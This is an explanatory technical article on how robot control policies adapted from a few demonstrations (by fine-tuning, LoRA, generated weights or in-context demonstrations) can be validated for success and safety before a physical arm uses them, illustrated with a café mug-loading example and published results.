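# Validating rapidly adapted robot control policies before a physical robot acts on them

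## What changes when a robot policy is adapted, and what must be checked

A robot control policy is a function that turns a robot's observations, and any accompanying instruction, into motor actions. Engineers used to write these functions by hand for each task. Many now train them on recorded demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot remotely, moves its arm by hand, or does the task in front of a camera. Some trained policies can later be adapted to a new task with a handful of further demonstrations. The base policy is the policy before adaptation, the adapted policy is the policy afterward, and the adaptation procedure is the fixed method used to get from the first to the second.

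Robot policies can now be adapted quickly. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the company's model learns a simple new task in seconds from a single example. NVIDIA reports that the robotics firm Skild AI went from recording a demonstration of plant potting to an autonomous run on hardware in 11 minutes. Both are companies' own figures, but even much slower adaptation would be faster than validation. Validation, which means gathering evidence that a policy is fit for its intended use, can still take hours or days of supervised trials.

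Suppose a robot arm on a café counter has stacked plates for months under its base policy. One day after lunch, the owner guides the arm ten times through a new task, lifting a mug from a tray, turning it upside down, and setting it in a rack. A program uses the ten demonstrations to produce an adapted policy within minutes. The owner wants the arm to load mugs that afternoon, while her staff reach across the counter.

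### The control loop

When the policy runs, a camera takes a picture, the policy computes an action, such as moving two centimetres to the left, and the motors carry it out. This moves the arm, and perhaps the mug, so the next picture is different, and the policy computes its next action from that picture. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) explains the same loop with a robot that places a mug. It stresses that the task is complete only when the physical world has changed in the right way, since a gripper can close without holding the mug.

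A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that reach the goal. The base policy in an arm like this is now often a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. Success rates for VLAs and similar general-purpose policies depend heavily on the tasks and test conditions, and mean very little without them. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) tested five such policies on real arms and found success rates between 5% and 31.6% in the tests that people set up and graded by hand. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that fifteen of eighteen policies scored above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks.

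### How small errors compound

A policy can copy its demonstrator closely and still fail when it runs. Suppose the adapted policy puts the gripper a few millimetres too far left on the first mug. None of the ten demonstrations contains the resulting view, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and a second wrong action brings the arm to a view even less like the training data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard name for this problem, covariate shift. The states the policy meets differ from those in its training data because its own actions produced them.

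*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the classic bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visited. Then the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. This is because the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first slip at each of the T steps, and after a slip it may go wrong at all of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. If loading a mug takes 200 steps and ε is one in a thousand, a simple count gives 0.2 slips per rollout, but the bound allows an excess penalty of 40. This is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the excess does grow quadratically with T.

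Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert give the correct action for the states it reached, and adds those answers to the training data. Under suitable conditions, the extra cost then grows only in proportion to T. This is awkward for the café, because collecting the corrections on the real arm means letting an unvalidated policy move it.

Imitation errors can be worse when actions are continuous, such as joint angles. A learned angle almost never equals the demonstrated one exactly, so error has to be measured as a distance instead of a count of mistakes. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has a larger error in execution than on the demonstrator's data, by a factor that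 grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. In a simulation they built to be hard in this way, plain imitation drifted badly, and in the long run every learned policy did worse than sending no command at all.

There are ways around this result. Policies that generate actions by removing noise from random samples (diffusion policies) drifted less in the same simulation, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation is enough if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, but ten careful, near-identical demonstrations of loading a mug have very little spread.

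### Evidence about one policy and decisions about another

If π₀ is the base policy, D the ten demonstrations and A the adaptation procedure, then the adapted policy is π₁ = A(π₀, D). Everything the owner has learned from months of watching the robot handle plates is evidence about π₀ under the conditions in which it ran, including the camera position, lighting, plates and motor controller. She needs to judge π₁ under this afternoon's conditions, before it has moved the arm.

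Some of the old evidence carries over to π₁. If hardware limits the gripper's force, that limit still holds. But any claim that depended on how π₀ chose its actions, including the claim that it could handle plates, needs a new argument. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) therefore checks each newly fine-tuned candidate for the loss of skills that earlier updates added.

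The same applies to procedures that supply the demonstrations as extra input and leave the policy's weights (its trained numerical parameters) unchanged. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in a monograph also called *Physical AI*, calls for version control and regression tests when learning changes the weights, and contrasts this with adaptation through context. The café seems to need these checks in both cases, because a bad demonstration can send the arm into the rack without changing any weights. The demonstration therefore has to count as part of the adapted policy.

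A policy's performance depends as much on the conditions it runs in as on its weights. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned one VLA and tested the same checkpoint in two simulators. It got 97.65% success on LIBERO and 0 out of 68 on a set of industrial scenarios. This result calls for caution because it comes from a single-author company paper that presents its own validation tool. All seven VLAs in the industrial test also scored zero while a scripted controller scored 100%, which may point to some mismatch between the models and the second simulator. But the robot's owner should worry about mismatches too. The Shanghai team lists mundane ones, such as a gripper command with its sign reversed or scaling constants from another robot, that can spoil an otherwise correct output.

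Testing a policy on the physical robot also takes hours. Sandhu and colleagues measured 14.8 attempts an hour for manual testing, with about four hours of active human work per hundred attempts. At that rate, a hundred attempts at the mug rack take six and three-quarter hours. Their automated method starts each attempt from whatever scene the last one left behind. It reaches 23 attempts an hour and cuts the human work to five minutes per hundred, but a hundred attempts still take more than four hours. Researchers typically compare policies using 20 to 30 attempts, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). That many would fit into about two hours but give only a coarse estimate. If the owner adds an eleventh demonstration because the arm fumbles the espresso cups, she has a new policy and has to repeat the tests.

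Physical trials can also do damage, so they need some protection against the behaviour they are meant to reveal. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt may break an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan. Sandhu and colleagues limited their robots' speed and force and set exclusion zones in the workspace.

### Task success and safety

If the adapted policy loaded every mug but would also strike a hand in its path, a hundred rollouts at an empty counter would still show a 100% success rate and zero collisions. Those results would not measure how the policy behaves around hands, because no rollout included one.

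Success usually depends only on the end state, such as the mug being in the rack, while safety depends on every moment along the way. In *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each simulated task therefore has a set of goal conditions and a separate set of constraints that apply at every time step, such as a minimum gap between robot and obstacle. Some scenes contain simulated human hands holding objects, at first still, then moving, then in postures absent from the training data.

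The gap between task success and safety is now fairly well documented. Fan and colleagues took rollouts from existing simulated benchmarks and scored them afterwards against up to eight constraints, including a 200-newton ceiling on contact force and a 5-millimetre limit on moving objects unrelated to the task. The fifteen LIBERO policies with more than 90% success broke at least one constraint in 18–28% of their rollouts. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful rollouts did. Greater success did not bring greater safety either. GR00T-N1.7 beat the older OpenVLA-7B by 24.8 points on success but complied with the constraints less often (72.0% against 77.4%). Some breaches are slight, since moving an unrelated object six millimetres counts as one. The scenes also contain no people, so a policy that would hit a person's hand could still meet every constraint.

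Adding a generic safety reminder to the instruction does not reliably make a robot policy act safely. In *SafeStage* (2026), 23.90% of all rollouts completed the task but violated its safety requirement. When the researchers added such a reminder, 69.98% of the successful rollouts were still unsafe.

A new task can change what counts as safe. Fan and colleagues forbid tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees, as a proxy for spilling, but they drop the rule when a robot has to put a bottle in a wine rack. The mug task needs the same exemption because the arm must turn each mug over, but if a mug on the tray is half full, the rule matters again. This issue did not come up during the months the robot spent stacking plates.

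### Offline and closed-loop tests

The owner could hold back one of the ten demonstrations, adapt the policy on the other nine, then give it the held-back images and compare the actions it outputs with the recorded ones. This offline test takes seconds and endangers nobody, because it uses recorded data and the robot doesn't move.

Every image in a test on recorded demonstrations comes from a run in which a person was in control. If the policy would have strayed left at step 20, the test still shows it the demonstrator's view at step 21. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes on-expert error, measured on the demonstrator's states, from trajectory error, measured when the policy runs on its own. The bounds above describe how much the two can differ. The Shanghai team adds that agreement with recorded actions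 doesn't measure how the policy responds to disturbances during contact, such as a mug catching on the rim of the rack. Only a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, covers these situations. It can be run on the arm or in a simulator.

Offline checks are still useful as a first filter because they take little effort. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a shared standard for connecting policies to robots and simulators, connects a policy to an environment only after the configuration files and message structure pass its checks.

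An offline test can reveal that a policy is unsafe around a hand, but it can't establish that the policy is safe. The owner can show the policy a recorded image of a hand in front of the rack. If the next action heads straight for the hand, she has found a serious problem at no risk. If it turns away, she has learned only about that action and still doesn't know where the arm would be a second later.

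### Validation and formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a specified set. An engineer might prove that the motor controller never lets the gripper exceed a certain speed, whatever action the policy outputs. No number of rollouts could prove this, because a finite set of rollouts can't cover infinitely many possible inputs.

The proof covers only the stated property. An arm proven to move slowly can still drop mugs or press on a hand. Proving that the gripper never touches a hand requires assumptions about where hands may be and how fast they may move, and the proof does not cover a waiter who reaches in faster than assumed. Validation must check whether the assumed speed fits this café and whether the camera detects hands as reliably as the proof assumes.

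People also make the opposite mistake of treating a good test record as proof. Fan and colleagues define a policy's safety rate as the share of rollouts that complied with the constraints they chose to score, and they state that it does not certify physical safety. A hundred rollouts in which the arm avoided a dummy hand would likewise be useful evidence, but they would not prove that the arm would avoid the hand in the next rollout.

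### One adapted policy and the procedure behind it

Suppose the vendor of the café's software advertises that policies adapted from ten demonstrations succeed 90% of the time. This figure describes the adaptation procedure, averaged over many tasks and many customers' demonstrations. It could mean that every adapted policy loads nine mugs out of ten, or that nine adapted policies out of ten load every mug and the tenth loads none. In the second case, the owner can conclude from a single loaded mug that she has one of the good policies, but in the first case she learns almost nothing from it.

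The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is also about procedures. It shows that no method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy can perform well across a certain family of problems. It does not show that the particular policy on the café's arm will drift.

Conversely, evidence about one policy does not show how the next one will behave. The owner may test the mug policy all evening and find that it behaves well, even with a dummy hand on the counter. The policy that the same procedure makes tomorrow, from ten demonstrations with soup bowls, may still never stop for a hand. The vendor's average would not settle that question either, unless the vendor had tested with hands in the way. The Shanghai team asks developers to report uncertainty across trials and across training runs. The vendor needs both to find out which of the two situations lies behind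 the 90%, so it has to make several policies and test each several times.

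## Adapting a policy by changing its weights

The most direct way to turn ten demonstrations into a new policy is to continue training the old one. A loss function L(θ; D) measures how far the actions of a policy with weights θ are from those recorded in the demonstrations D, usually as a squared distance. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training repeats this step, often thousands of times. With only ten demonstrations, the result depends heavily on the initial weights.

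### Finding weights that learn quickly

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, searches directly for good starting weights. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu et al., 2017) applied it to robots that learn from camera images. The method needs a large set of training tasks, with at least two demonstrations of each. Dᵢ and Dᵢ′ denote two demonstrations of task i. One round of training goes as follows.

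1. For each task in a batch, take a gradient step on one demonstration: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; Dᵢ), where α sets the size of the step. This is the inner update.
2. Measure the loss of the updated weights on the other demonstration, L(θᵢ′; Dᵢ′). The sum of these losses over the batch is the outer loss.
3. Change the original weights θ so that the outer loss falls: θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; Dᵢ′), where β is a second step size and the gradient is taken with respect to θ.

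Training evaluates the policy with the adapted weights θᵢ′ but improves θ, the weights before the inner update. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is (I − α∇²L(θ; Dᵢ)) ∇L(θᵢ′; Dᵢ′). The second-derivative term ∇²L accounts for how a change in θ would alter the inner update. Training therefore favours starting weights from which one step on one demonstration improves the policy a lot.

A policy with only two weights, w and b, shows the effect. Its action is w × b, and the correct action c is +1 if the mug belongs in the left rack and −1 if it belongs in the right. Before any demonstration, the best compromise is an action of 0, which the policy produces for any w when b = 0. Ordinary training on both tasks together therefore leaves w undetermined. One inner step on the loss (wb − c)² from b = 0 leaves w unchanged and moves b to 2αwc, so the new action is 2αw²c. If α = 0.02 and w =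 1, the action covers 4% of the distance to c. If w = 5, the action equals c. If w = 0, the policy never learns. These starting points perform equally well before the demonstration, and only the outer loss distinguishes them.

Finn and colleagues did something similar by adding a vector of extra weights to one hidden layer of their network. The vector is multiplied by a matrix that controls how far a gradient step shifts the layer's output. They report that this made meta-learning much more stable.

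The outer loss uses a second demonstration because the policy could reduce its loss on the first by memorising it. The second shows the same task with the objects in different places, so an update scores well only if it also works for a new layout. This is still an offline measure, and Finn and colleagues state that they do not address compounding errors. The training also gives no reason to expect fast learning on a task unlike any in the training set.

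### The 2017 placing experiment

For their physical test, Finn and colleagues used one seven-jointed arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The arm held an object and had to put it into a target container and ignore two others. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset had steered the arm through 1,293 demonstrations with about 100 objects. The researchers then tested the policy on 18 tasks with objects absent from training. For each task, the policy received one demonstration, was updated with five gradient steps, and made four attempts with the objects rearranged, for a total of 72 attempts.

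The adapted policies succeeded 90% of the time. Two comparison networks, trained on the same data, succeeded 25% of the time. One received the demonstration's last image as an additional input, and the other received the whole demonstration. Both put the object into an arbitrary container. There were three containers on the table, so a random choice would be right a third of the time.

A variant learned from video alone, without the demonstrator's actions. The inner update normally needs those actions to compute a loss, so during meta-training this variant learned a substitute loss computed from the network's internal activations. It scored 68.33%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 72 attempts, so the actual count is unclear.

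A "new task" in this experiment meant new objects. The arm had practised placing things into containers throughout its training, and the demonstration showed it which container to choose. The researchers had also hand-programmed the gripper's final release. Turning a mug upside down before putting it on a rack would require a new movement, and Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks varied little apart from the objects. The 90% success rate describes the adaptation procedure across 18 adapted policies. Each policy had only four attempts, far too few to establish its own success rate.

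### Inferring the task while the weights stay fixed

The rival network that took the whole demonstration as input followed the design in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), in which a network receives a complete demonstration and the current observation and outputs an action. Each training example used two demonstrations of one task. The network received all of the first and a single state from the second, and had to output the action recorded at that state. Once trained, it can attempt a new task from a new demonstration without changing its weights. The tasks involved stacking blocks into specified towers with a Fetch robot arm, and the network received the blocks' coordinates instead of images. According to Finn and colleagues, earlier work of this kind had relied on 10,000 or more demonstrations, which may explain why the design did badly with 1,300.

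Meta-reinforcement learning applies a related idea to robots that learn from rewards. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a numerical score for each attempt. The "meta" version trains on many tasks that differ in some hidden respect z, such as the weight of a mug or which of two racks earns the reward. One network estimates z from the robot's recent observations, actions and rewards. The policy, written π(a | s, z), then chooses an action a based on the current state s and that estimate. On a new task, the robot alternates between acting and revising its estimate of z, usually without changing its weights.

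Adaptation can be quick when the robot only has to estimate one hidden quantity, because that takes much less data than learning a whole skill. But the data come from the robot's own attempts, so the arm in the café would have to try the task near people before anyone had seen how it would behave once adapted. Those trials would need their own constraints.

### Fine-tuning a large pretrained policy

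Robot learning has since moved to much larger models and much more data. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces the change from compact networks to policies with billions of weights, through Google's RT-1 and RT-2 and the openly released OpenVLA. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, compared with the 1,293 short demonstrations of 2017. Developers usually train a general policy on large collections of robot and web data, then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on demonstrations from the place where it will work.

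The fine-tuning stage closely resembles MAML's inner update, repeated many more times, but the outer loss is no longer used. Differentiating through the inner update takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights, and developers now rely on broad pretraining to produce weights that adapt quickly, generally without training for that property.

Models vary a great deal in how many demonstrations they need. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On its ten tasks about spatial layout, five of the six models reached 97–99% success when trained on all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, or five per task on average, the same five ranged from 31% to 94%. Newer models did not always learn faster. With 25 demonstrations, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 reached 44.8%, while its successors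 N1.6 and N1.7 reached 4.5% and 27.5%, though both did slightly better than N1.5 on longer tasks. NVIDIA had reported that each release improved on the last as a general-purpose policy before fine-tuning.

A high score on a full benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the café owner that a VLA will learn from ten demonstrations. Even the low-data figures may be somewhat inflated, because Chand and Villa Floran saved several versions of each model during training, ran each version through 400 simulated rollouts, and reported the best. At the manual rate of 14.8 attempts an hour that Sandhu and colleagues measured, 400 rollouts on a real arm would take 27 hours for each version.

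### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Most of a VLA's weights are in matrices that multiply vectors. LoRA replaces a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and training changes only A and B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, A and B together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. B normally starts at zero, so the policy behaves exactly like the base policy until the first training step.

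LoRA saves memory, and it may also help when data are scarce. *Visible Touch* (2026) describes fine-tuning π0.5, a VLA from the US company Physical Intelligence, on at most 100 recorded episodes per task. (The name is unrelated to π₀, the symbol for a base policy.) The paper reports that training all the weights on so little data overfits, meaning the model fits its few examples too closely to cope with anything else. LoRA kept most of what the model had learned in pretraining.

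Training only a small number of weights can still change behaviour a lot. The product BA can alter every entry of W, and every camera image passes through the altered matrix, including images of plates the arm already handled well.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson et al., 2026) studied where in the network to make such a correction. The researchers fine-tuned five VLAs one part at a time and measured how far each part's weights moved relative to their original size. Changes in lighting and colour mostly moved the part that processes images. Reworded instructions moved the language part, and unfamiliar objects moved both the image part and the part that produces actions. The researchers then built a diagnostic that estimates this pattern before any training, using ten images and instructions from the new setting. It gives a higher rank to the parts that seem to need more change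 and freezes those that seem to need almost none.

The tests used a physical xArm-7, a seven-jointed arm, with a VLA of 7.5 billion weights and 20 demonstrations per condition. The diagnostic took about 90 seconds. Training the correction took 20 minutes, against 55 for full fine-tuning. In the language test, which reworded the instructions, the unadapted policy succeeded in 5 of 30 rollouts and full fine-tuning in 22. The selective method succeeded in 21 while training 3.1 million weights, about 0.04% of the total. LoRA spread evenly across the network trained a similar number of weights but succeeded in only 7. In a second scene with further changes, which none of the methods had trained on, the selective method succeeded 16 times, full fine-tuning 11 times, the unadapted policy four times, and evenly spread LoRA once.

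These results are good evidence that placement matters when the correction is very small. They don't show that training 0.04% of the weights works as well as training all of them, because 30 rollouts are too few to establish that 21 and 22 successes reflect equal success rates. Syed and colleagues stopped every method after ten passes through the data, and they note that full fine-tuning might have done better in the unfamiliar scenes if stopped earlier. New wording is also a mild change compared with a new task. The test closest to the café's mugs required the arm to grasp a teapot by its spout instead of its handle. The unadapted policy failed all 30 rollouts. The selective method, which trained 60 million weights, succeeded 13 times, and full fine-tuning succeeded 11 times.

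### Generating the correction directly

Even LoRA took 20 minutes of training on the xArm-7. *Robotic Policy Adaptation via Weight-Space Meta-Learning* (Bianchi, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) presents WIZARD, which needs no training on the new task. A second network takes the task as input and outputs the LoRA matrices.

The researchers first trained a separate LoRA correction for each of a set of known tasks. They passed each task's instruction and demonstration videos through the VLA's own encoder to get a list of numbers describing the task. The second network learned to predict the correction from this description. For a new task, it needs an instruction and a short video, but not the demonstrator's actions, and it generates 46.1 million weights in 0.07 seconds.

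The training loss compares generated weights with trained ones without running the resulting policy. When the loss compared only the individual weights, or the weights and their overall direction, the generated policies failed every rollout. They began to work once the loss also compared the scale of the weights in each layer. Bianchi and colleagues observe that small differences in the size of the weights can greatly change a robot's movements.

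In simulation, the researchers trained WIZARD on three of the four LIBERO collections and tested it on the fourth. On the spatial tasks, its success rate averaged 40%. Four of the ten generated policies succeeded in 76–90% of their rollouts, and the other six succeeded in 28% or fewer, including one that never succeeded. The same VLA fine-tuned on the other three collections averaged 19%, and corrections trained separately on each of the test tasks averaged 97%. In a separate comparison with a single demonstration per task, WIZARD averaged 33%. WIZARD averaged 3% on the collection with unfamiliar objects, and on the long tasks no generated policy completed a whole task.

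WIZARD did far better on tasks close to its training data. When Bianchi and colleagues trained it on eight tasks from each collection and tested it on the remaining two, it succeeded in 60–100% of rollouts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training tasks did about as well on the held-out tasks, and better on the long ones. On a physical Franka arm, WIZARD adapted a base policy that had already trained on 30 episodes from the same robot. Over 30 attempts per task, it raised success at picking up a cup from 30% to 63%, but at picking up a marker only from 10% to 17%.

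As with the vendor's 90%, the café owner could not tell from the average whether her mug policy was like the four that mostly worked or the six that mostly failed.

### How success depends on the number of demonstrations

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured how the number of demonstrations affects a policy's success on a physical robot. The robot was an SO-101, a small arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. It had 30 seconds to put a green ball into a basket while ignoring two red ones. Cowling trained several types of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set included in the next larger one, and tested every policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The table gives successes out of rollouts for four of these types. ACT is a fairly small network trained without a pretrained base policy, and SmolVLA is a compact VLA.

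| Method | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, from scratch | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, action part fine-tuned | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA, action part fine-tuned | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| π0.5, LoRA | 1/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

With more demonstrations, ACT went from failing almost every rollout to succeeding in 37 of 40. Recordings from the joints and wrist camera show how it improved. With 12 demonstrations, the gripper usually closed beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100, both problems had nearly disappeared. The fine-tuned π0.5 did far better than ACT when demonstrations were few, as they would be for the café owner, but with 12 it still failed in 24 of 40 rollouts.

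The right-hand side of the table is harder to interpret. Cowling used the same number of training steps for every set, so a policy with 200 demonstrations trained on each recorded moment about a seventeenth as often as one with 12. π0.5 may have levelled off because it had too little training, or because Cowling froze the part of the model that processes images and language. Chand and Villa Floran found that freezing this part of π0.5 lowered its score on LIBERO's spatial tasks by 23 points and its success on long tasks from 98% to 47%. Cowling lists the freezing as a possible explanation but did not test it.

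The last row shows that fine-tuning can run without errors and still produce a useless policy. Across all sets, policies trained with LoRA succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts, while policies trained by updating the whole action part succeeded in 130 of 200. The arm moved in every LoRA rollout but mostly missed the ball. LoRA had worked on the xArm-7, so the settings were probably at fault. Making the training steps ten times larger improved one LoRA policy from 0 to 5 successes in 10.

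Demonstrations can also teach a policy unintended behavior. Cowling's demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. When trained on these recordings, a fourth kind of policy, Diffusion Policy, never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts, and SmolVLA never started in 94 of 200. After Cowling cut the pause from the demonstrations, Diffusion Policy failed to start in only 15 of 150. If the café owner hesitates before she guides the arm towards each mug, the adapted policy may learn to wait.

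### A fixed set of weights to test

Every method that changes weights produces a file. In the xArm-7 language test, the correction's 3.1 million weights would take up about 6 megabytes at two bytes each. The owner can keep every version, record which demonstrations produced it, and remove the correction if it performs badly, which restores the base policy's weights exactly. She can also run the base and adapted policies on the same recorded images and list the cases in which their actions differ. Comparing their weights directly is less useful, because a small numerical difference can produce a large difference in movement, as the WIZARD experiments showed.

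Saving the weights in a file also allows trials to accumulate. If the arm makes ten attempts at the mug rack today and ten tomorrow with the same weights, in comparable conditions, both sets are evidence about the same policy. Cowling ran twelve pairs of tests, each using a stored policy twice on the same ten arrangements. The two scores in a pair differed by two successes out of ten on average, and 40 of the 120 individual results changed. Rollouts with the same weights can therefore have different outcomes. Small differences in the scene can change the result, and so can the random numbers that many policies use to generate their actions.

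The owner needs to store the weights, because running the same training program on the same demonstrations again can produce a different policy. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which it uses the data. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 50 demonstrations with the same settings, and the four policies scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10. If the owner tested the one that scored 9 and then repeated the adaptation on the café's computer, the arm could run one like the others. She needs to install the file she tested, with the same camera settings, action scaling and numerical precision.

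## Adapting a policy by showing it a demonstration as input

The café owner can also teach her robot a task without producing a new file of weights, by giving the policy a recorded demonstration as an extra input alongside the camera images. This is called in-context adaptation. The policy computes a = f(o, d; θ), where a is the action, o is what the robot currently observes, d is the demonstration and θ is the weights, which stay fixed. A different demonstration can produce a different action for the same observation, just as a different verbal instruction can.

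A fixed function can do a new task in this way if its training forced it to use the demonstration. Suppose the training data contain many scenes with a mug and two racks. The correct rack is sometimes the left one and sometimes the right, and only the demonstration shows which. The policy can't predict the action from the camera image alone, so it can reduce its training error only by relating the demonstration to the scene. With enough variety in the training data, it learns a general ability to find the matching objects and do with them what the demonstrator did. It can then do a new task when given a new demonstration, with no change to its weights. The 2017 block-stacking network of Duan and colleagues worked this way.

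A demonstration in the input doesn't always help. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), researchers used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to control robots directly. Across 340 combinations of task and layout, it succeeded 22.9% of the time with no demonstration, 17.9% with one given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one described in text. The researchers suggest the model may have already understood the tasks and lacked only precision, but they did not test this explanation.

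### GEN-1.5

GEN-1.5, which Generalist AI announced in August 2026, has an input window of 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. To teach it a task, a user drags a recording of 3 to 12 seconds into the window, and the robot's latest observations fill the rest. The recording includes movements as well as images, and can come from a person using a pair of handheld grippers or from an earlier run of the robot.

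Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten tasks when it had one demonstration in its input, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The company calls the tasks simple and short. They included stacking two cups, unzipping a pencil pouch and turning a phone upside down (IoT Tech News, 2026). When the company instead trained the model for ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The announcement does not include the number of attempts for either figure.

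The fine-tuned versions also learned from about fifty times as many demonstrations, so the gap between 59% and 83% does not isolate the effect of changing the weights. Most of those demonstrations would not have fitted into the input, because two 12-second recordings leave only six seconds for what the robot is currently seeing.

The ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI infers that fine-tuning slightly rearranged existing knowledge. But as with WIZARD, a small change in the weights can change the robot's movements a lot, so the café owner can't assume that the arm still handles plates as before.

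Nobody knows exactly why the in-context method works in GEN-1.5. Generalist AI did not train the model for it, and pretraining used continuous stretches of activity, with no recordings spliced into the input. One of the company's guesses is that physical work is repetitive, which would reward a model for detecting and continuing patterns. The lack of a settled explanation makes it hard to predict which tasks will fail, and the company describes skills learned this way as "more brittle" than fine-tuned ones.

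Users can also combine demonstrations. Given one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, GEN-1.5 did both in sequence and added connecting movements that appeared in neither demonstration. If the owner had tested "lift the mug" and "load the rack" separately, the movements between them would still be untested.

### Following a video of a person

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model that takes as input a video of a whole task, which may be filmed in another room and show human hands. Skild AI compared two versions of the policy, one given a demonstration and the other a verbal instruction, with the same training data and nearly the same design. After training on 100,000 hours of data, the demonstration version succeeded on 66% of steps in unseen tasks, and the verbal version on 9%. With 1,000 hours, the verbal version did better on familiar tasks,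 by 53% to 43%.

These are also a company's own figures, and they measure success per step. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that the next one could still be scored. Some of S1's tasks last ten minutes and have dozens of steps. A robot with an independent 66% chance of success at each step would finish a ten-step task unaided about 1.6% of the time. This is not an estimate for S1, because real steps vary in difficulty and don't fail independently, but S1's 66% and GEN-1.5's 59% clearly measure different things.

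Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, explain in more detail how a human video can guide a robot. Their system repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how far the robot has got through the task and finds the matching part of the video.
2. It predicts what the robot's own cameras would see as the task moves forward from there.
3. It computes actions that should bring those views about.

The first step matters because people and robots work at different speeds. The model succeeded 21% of the time when given the entire video at once, 29% when given a segment chosen by clock time, and 45% when given a segment chosen by progress through the task. The full system reached 62%. It was trained to predict the robot movements that corresponded to the next part of the video, instead of those a fixed time ahead.

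Chen and colleagues tested HOST with a two-armed robot on 50 tasks that required skills absent from its training data, making 20 attempts at each. They report that HOST acquired a usable skill for every task. The 62% average seems to come from the subset on which they also tested rival methods. The best rival, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, reached 56%. HOST took 29 seconds on average to acquire a skill, essentially the time needed to record the video, while collecting the rival's data and training it took at least four hours per task.

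### Replaying a stored demonstration

In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, which took 17 hours, and built a system called MT3 that looks up the right one and replays it. MT3 first uses the verbal description of the task to find recordings of the same kind of task, then picks the one whose object best matches the shape and position of the object in front of the robot. It estimates how the object's position differs from the recording, moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point, and repeats the recorded motion without using the camera.

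MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of attempts on the 1,000 demonstrated tasks and 68% of attempts on 100 further tasks with objects that were not in its recordings. The researchers made only two attempts per task, so these figures estimate the method's overall success rate, not its success rate on any single task.

The café owner could check much of MT3's behaviour before the arm moved. The system can overlay its estimate of the mug's position on the camera's three-dimensional image, and she can stop it if the estimate is wrong. This would catch some errors in estimating position, which caused 23.9% of the failures on demonstrated tasks. For example, the system sometimes failed to detect a kettle's spout and approached the kettle from the wrong side. She also knows which motion to expect once the replay begins.

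S1 is less predictable because it adapts more. In one of Skild AI's examples, the video showed someone watering a plant with a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup. Such adaptation is useful, but it means a recording does not fully determine what the arm will do.

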